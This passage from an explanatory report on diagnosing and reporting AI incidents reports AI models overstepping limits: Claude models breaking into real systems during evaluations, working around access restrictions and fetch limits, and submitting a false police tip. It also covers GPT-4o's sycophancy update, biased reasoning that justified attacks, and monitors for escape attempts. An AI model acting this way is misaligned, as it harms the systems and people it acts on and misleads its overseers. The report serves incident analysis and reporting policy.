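If a predicted failure step is off by three, a person reading the log will probably still notice the error. A program that restarts the agent from the predicted step needs more precision. Restarting three steps too late keeps the original error in the history, while restarting three steps too early only repeats some work. A score that treats both misses alike is therefore a poor measure of how useful a prediction is for automatic repair.

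All these methods work from the record of a run, and they label only the agent, the step and the type of error. They can trace a failure to the search at step 4, but they can't establish that a reward used months earlier made the model careless with addresses, because the record contains no evidence about training.

### Naming the type of failure

MAST, which Cemri and colleagues published in 2025, is the best-known list of failure types for groups of agents. According to *If You Want Coherence, Orchestrate a Team of Rivals* (2026), they worked with expert annotators to develop it from 150 runs, then produced a dataset of more than 1,600 annotated runs. MAST has 14 failure modes in three groups: faults in the system's design, misalignment between agents, and failures to verify the result. Agreement among the annotators, corrected for chance, was 0.88.

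That agreement is high, but it is among experts who helped develop the categories, and other people may agree less. In *The Collaboration Tax* (2026), four expert annotators had an agreement of 0.398 when judging whether agents had properly grounded what they told each other, for example by checking a count before reporting it. The gap between the figures shows that expertise alone doesn't make this kind of label reliable, though the papers studied different failures, so it doesn't make one taxonomy better.

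Many MAST categories describe a symptom rather than its cause. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) lists how often each occurs, and the most common of those it describes are repeating an earlier step (15.7%), acting against one's own stated reasoning (13.2%) and disobeying the task specification (11.8%). An agent might repeat a step because it lost the earlier result, because the tool returned nothing, or because nobody told it when to stop. The "step repetition" category is therefore useful for counting failures and deciding which to investigate first, but not for identifying the repair.

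A failure may also fit several categories or none. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) lets annotators apply more than one label because several causes can interact. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) applied the failure taxonomy MAST to three failures by forecasting agents. Two fitted well, but in the third, the agents tried to reach a consensus and anchored on a midpoint, which matched no single entry.

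The researchers chose code 2.4 as the closest match and described it as agents settling on different interpretations of the same target. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* lists code 2.4 as withholding information. Someone who pooled the codes from both papers without reading the descriptions would count two different failures as the same one.

### The April 2025 sycophancy update

The most useful public example of a failure that began in training is an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI finished releasing it on April 25, 2025, and began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the model had begun to please users in harmful ways, such as by validating doubts, fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions.

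Among other changes, the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI notes that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but the rating doesn't show whether the answer was false, rude, or correct but unwelcome. A thumbs-up is just as ambiguous, because a user may like an answer for being right or for being flattering. Binary preferences hide the same distinction, but these ratings came from people judging their own conversations.

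OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. This could happen without anyone changing that signal. Suppose the primary reward gives an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.5, while users' ratings give them 0.4 and 0.9. If the ratings are added with a weight of 0.5, the honest answer wins by 1.00 to 0.95. At a weight of 0.7, the flattering answer wins by 1.13 to 1.08, even though the primary reward still scores the honest answer 0.3 higher.

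Sycophancy is partly a problem of how changes combine. OpenAI had tested changes to user feedback, memory and the freshness of the model's data, and each had looked beneficial on its own. Any of them might have been harmless without the others. In what it called an early assessment, the company said only that each change "may have played a part". Retraining the model with one change removed at a time would have given stronger evidence, but it would have been expensive.

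#### What the evaluations missed

Before the launch, OpenAI had run several kinds of check:

| Check | Result | Why it missed the problem |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Generally good | They weren't broad or deep enough to catch sycophancy |
| Safety evaluations | Didn't block the launch | They focused mostly on direct harm by malicious users |
| A/B test with a small group of users | Users seemed to like the model | The measures included the same kind of approval that the training rewarded |
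| Expert testers | Some said the behaviour "felt" slightly off | OpenAI launched the model anyway |

The A/B test was a weak check because it wasn't independent of the training signal. If a policy learns to earn approval by flattering people, a test that counts approval will record the flattery as an improvement.

The experts gave the least specific signal, but it was the one that pointed to a real problem. Some were more concerned about the model's tone and style, and the hands-on tests didn't explicitly cover sycophancy. So OpenAI had to choose between good numbers and a vague objection, and it went with the numbers, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

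OpenAI's Model Spec already explicitly discouraged sycophancy, but the company's process for approving a launch didn't test for it. A written rule can't help diagnose a failure if nobody measures compliance with it.

#### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI could make its first repairs without a full diagnosis. By the Sunday after the release, the model was clearly misbehaving, and that night the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before every conversation. On Monday it started to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

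*Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a forum copy of OpenAI's April 29 statement, says that the company "focused too much on short-term feedback". OpenAI's longer account of May 2 described several interacting changes. The first explanation wasn't wrong, but a developer who relied on it might have removed the thumbs-up reward and left in place the other changes that contributed.

The longer-term measures mostly concern testing and approval. OpenAI said it would add sycophancy evaluations to its deployment process, let behaviour problems block a launch even when the evidence was qualitative, and give more weight to hands-on testing. It also planned an optional early test phase for users and better checks against the Model Spec. These measures fit the diagnosis that the review process had failed. The list doesn't include a change to the thumbs-up reward, so OpenAI explained less about how it would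 prevent the same pressure from arising in training.

### When the stated cause changes

In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during cybersecurity evaluations. The models had to find a hidden piece of text in a fictional company's system. Their instructions said they had no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had left them connected.

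Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because Claude had repeatedly written that the systems were simulated. In a fuller assessment that September, Anthropic withdrew that explanation and found two forms of misalignment: biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in ways that justify what it is doing, and recklessness in pursuit of a task. The company conceded that its first account had relied too heavily on what Claude said it believed.

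The second investigation used the kind of test that would settle the question about the address leak. Researchers restarted the models from points in the original runs, edited the evidence the models saw, and checked whether their actions changed. If a mistaken belief had caused an attack, correcting the belief should have stopped it.

| Model | Conclusion during the original run | Result of the repeated runs |
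|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | The internet was simulated | Clearer signs of a real system barely changed its actions, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous |
| An internal research model | It was on a replica of the internet, until it realised otherwise and stopped | On most other runs it continued the attack |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | The target was a real company but part of the exercise | Clues that nobody had authorised the attack made it much less likely to proceed |

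All three models gained unauthorised access to real systems in exercises built by the same evaluation partner, but the repeated runs suggest that the models have different weaknesses. Opus 4.7 seems to need better judgement about authorisation, which would help less with a model that continues after seeing strong evidence of real harm. A coded report could have missed this difference by recording the same violation and the same cause, "misconfigured environment", for every incident. That cause would be partly correct, because Anthropic believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended.

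Anthropic also looked for a cause in training but found no definitive one. Some reinforcement learning runs contained biased reasoning, but its frequency didn't rise during training, so the tasks didn't seem to reward it directly. Adding more training environments for alignment reduced biased reasoning on a separate test. A remedy can work before anyone knows the cause, but it's then harder to predict where it will stop working.

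In a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so about 30% of the time. The newer models always stated first that the environment was simulated, which was true this time, so how they would behave on a real network remains uncertain.

Anthropic's first scan for incidents covered about 141,000 transcripts but missed a set from runs that also had internet access. The company found those transcripts in August, and they contained a fourth incident, from January. It then searched about 481 million transcripts. A lightweight first stage passed 9.2 million of them to Claude for review, and the search found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe.

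One of Anthropic's newer monitors, which reads a model's reasoning, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident even when given the transcript, because it accepted Mythos 5's claim that the environment was simulated. Anthropic's investigators had made much the same mistake in July. The company's live monitors, however, reliably caught such behaviour in tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that looks for attempts to escape a test environment or for unexpected internet access. It blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. This response depends on what the model does, so nobody has to determine what the model believed first.

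### The October report and the Philadelphia tip

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on October 9, covers less serious incidents on real websites. It sorts them into four categories:

- exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website when Claude should not have
- working around a restriction to reach data behind a token or a fee
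- using URL shorteners to get around limits in the tool that fetches web pages

These signals are attributed, but to different kinds of thing. The third and fourth specify a restriction that Claude evaded. The first specifies a technique, and the reader has to infer the rule against running commands on someone else's server. The second is a verdict without a criterion. "Should not have" could refer to the false content, the lack of permission or the sensitivity of the site, and each would need a different test.

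Anthropic says most of the incidents share an underlying pattern, which it calls "persistence". Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) quotes the definition: when Claude can't complete a task as given, it "works around a restriction instead of stopping". This is more general than the four categories and more useful for designing training, but it describes the behaviour without explaining why the model learned it.

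The best-known case in the report doesn't fit the pattern very well. On July 18, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One page belonged to PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where the public can send information to the Philadelphia police. Claude submitted a tip about an unsolved killing and left the name and contact fields empty. Prokerala's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) quotes part of the tip: "I recall seeing someone matching the description in the area."

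No restriction seems to have blocked Claude's task here. The evaluation had the model use live pages without separating harmless forms from sensitive ones, and filling in a form was a natural way to do the task. The violation was giving false information to the police. The evaluation's design looks like a major cause, along with the model's failure to recognise what the form was for. This reading is consistent with Anthropic's account, which attributes only "most" of the behaviours to persistence.

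Anthropic's remedies cover both possibilities. It told reporters it was modifying its training to make further misbehaviour less likely, which addresses the model, and it restricted its models' internet access during testing, which addresses the evaluation. The restriction works even if the diagnosis of persistence is wrong, because a model without access to a police website can't submit a form there. But it applies only during testing, so it doesn't protect a customer whose agent has a live browser.

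Anthropic told the police about the tip on October 7, 81 days after Claude submitted it. The police then found it in the website's records, marked as spam and never forwarded to investigators. The spam filter had limited the damage, but its flag didn't identify the sender as an AI model, so it gave no one a reason to call Anthropic. The police criticised the company for taking two months to report the incident (The Straits Times, *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police*, 2026).

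A delay like this includes the time the developer takes to detect the incident and the time it then takes to inform the people affected. Better monitoring would shorten the first, and a faster decision would shorten the second. Incident reports should give the dates of both detection and notification, because 81 days could mean that Anthropic found the tip in July and waited, or that it found the tip in October and called at once.

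### What reporting schemes ask for

Legal duties to report AI incidents depend mostly on harm. Article 73 of the EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to national authorities. The definition of a serious incident covers death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, and serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. It also covers breaches of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, which is the only criterion based on a broken rule.

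Under the EU AI Act, a provider must report a serious incident once it has established a causal link between its AI system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. A causal link here means that the system contributed to the harm. The report is usually due within 15 days of the provider becoming aware of the incident, and sooner for deaths and disrupted infrastructure. The first report may be incomplete, and the provider must investigate why the system failed after reporting.

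The EU's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose models goes further for the companies that sign it. Early reports cover the harm, the chain of events and the model involved. A later root-cause analysis has to describe the outputs that led to the incident and what contributed to them, including any failed safeguards. This order suits cases such as Anthropic's, where the events were clear weeks before the cause was.

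California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives developers of the most capable models 15 days after discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The report must include the date, the reasons the incident meets the legal definition, a short plain statement of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of a model, but it doesn't have to identify a cause. Three of the four kinds of incident in the definition involve actual harm. The fourth is a model deceiving its own developer to evade controls, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

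Two voluntary schemes serve researchers more than regulators. The OECD's 2025 common reporting framework has 29 criteria, covering the incident, its harms, its economic setting and the system's data, model and output. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported cases, has several taxonomies. One, from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, focuses on harm. Another, Goals, Methods and Failures, classifies incidents by the system's purpose, the technology it used and the technical failure responsible.

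| Scheme | Violated rule | Cause | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Only for breaches of fundamental-rights obligations | A likely link to the system, with an investigation afterwards | Yes |
| EU code of practice | No separate field | Yes, in a later report | Yes |
| SB 53 | The reasons the incident meets the legal definition | No | Usually, through the definition |
| Goals, Methods and Failures | No | Yes, as known or potential | Covered by another taxonomy |

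The Philadelphia tip probably wouldn't have triggered either law, because nobody suffered serious harm and the model wasn't deceiving its developer. But it revealed that an evaluation let a model act on random websites, and another site might not have had a good spam filter. Laws that focus mainly on harm will miss failures like this while they are still easy to fix.

### Early narratives and coded categories

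Codes let regulators count incidents. If 300 reports all have the code "disclosed private data", a regulator can find them, compare developers and see whether the number is rising. Reading 300 free-text narratives takes much longer, and two people may summarise them differently.

Reporters usually have to enter the cause code when they know least about the incident. Anthropic said its July analysis was limited because it wanted to disclose the incidents quickly. If a form had required a cause that month, "operational failure" would have been the obvious choice, and users of the database would have seen three infrastructure faults and no misalignment. The stated cause also determines who has to act. In July it implicated the people who configured the evaluation, and by September it also implicated the model.

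Requiring a company to fill in which law or policy it broke could also discourage reporting. The company may wait for its lawyers, or decide that an ambiguous case isn't an incident. This argument is based on incentives, and the cases here don't show how strong the effect is. Still, it is a reason to keep the first notice factual and separate from any admission of fault.

Categories can hide new kinds of failure. MAST had no separate code for the forecasting agents' mistake, and filing it under the nearest code would have hidden it in that code's total. An "other" option helps only if someone reads the entries. Open comments can also catch problems that have no category, as when testers of the sycophancy update said the model felt off.

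But a free-text report can still blame the wrong cause. Anthropic's July report was a narrative, and it gave the wrong explanation. The company could correct it because investigators could reread, edit and rerun the underlying record. Anthropic has since published the Mythos 5 transcript and given METR access to the others for an independent investigation. If a report preserves the evidence, or at least gives its location, later investigators can change how the incident is coded without reconstructing it.

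The taxonomy of Goals, Methods and Failures offers a partial solution by distinguishing known technical failures from potential ones. A reporting form could extend this by allowing several proposed causes, each with a date and a status such as suspected, tested or rejected. For the address leak, the first entry might list the search permission as suspected. After the repeated runs, the company could mark it as tested and add the model's willingness to share private data as a second cause.

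People affected by an incident often need much less information than a full diagnosis. In July, the Philadelphia police could have acted on a message with the date and text of the tip and a note that an AI model had written it. Knowing the root cause or which rule was violated would not have helped them find the tip sooner.
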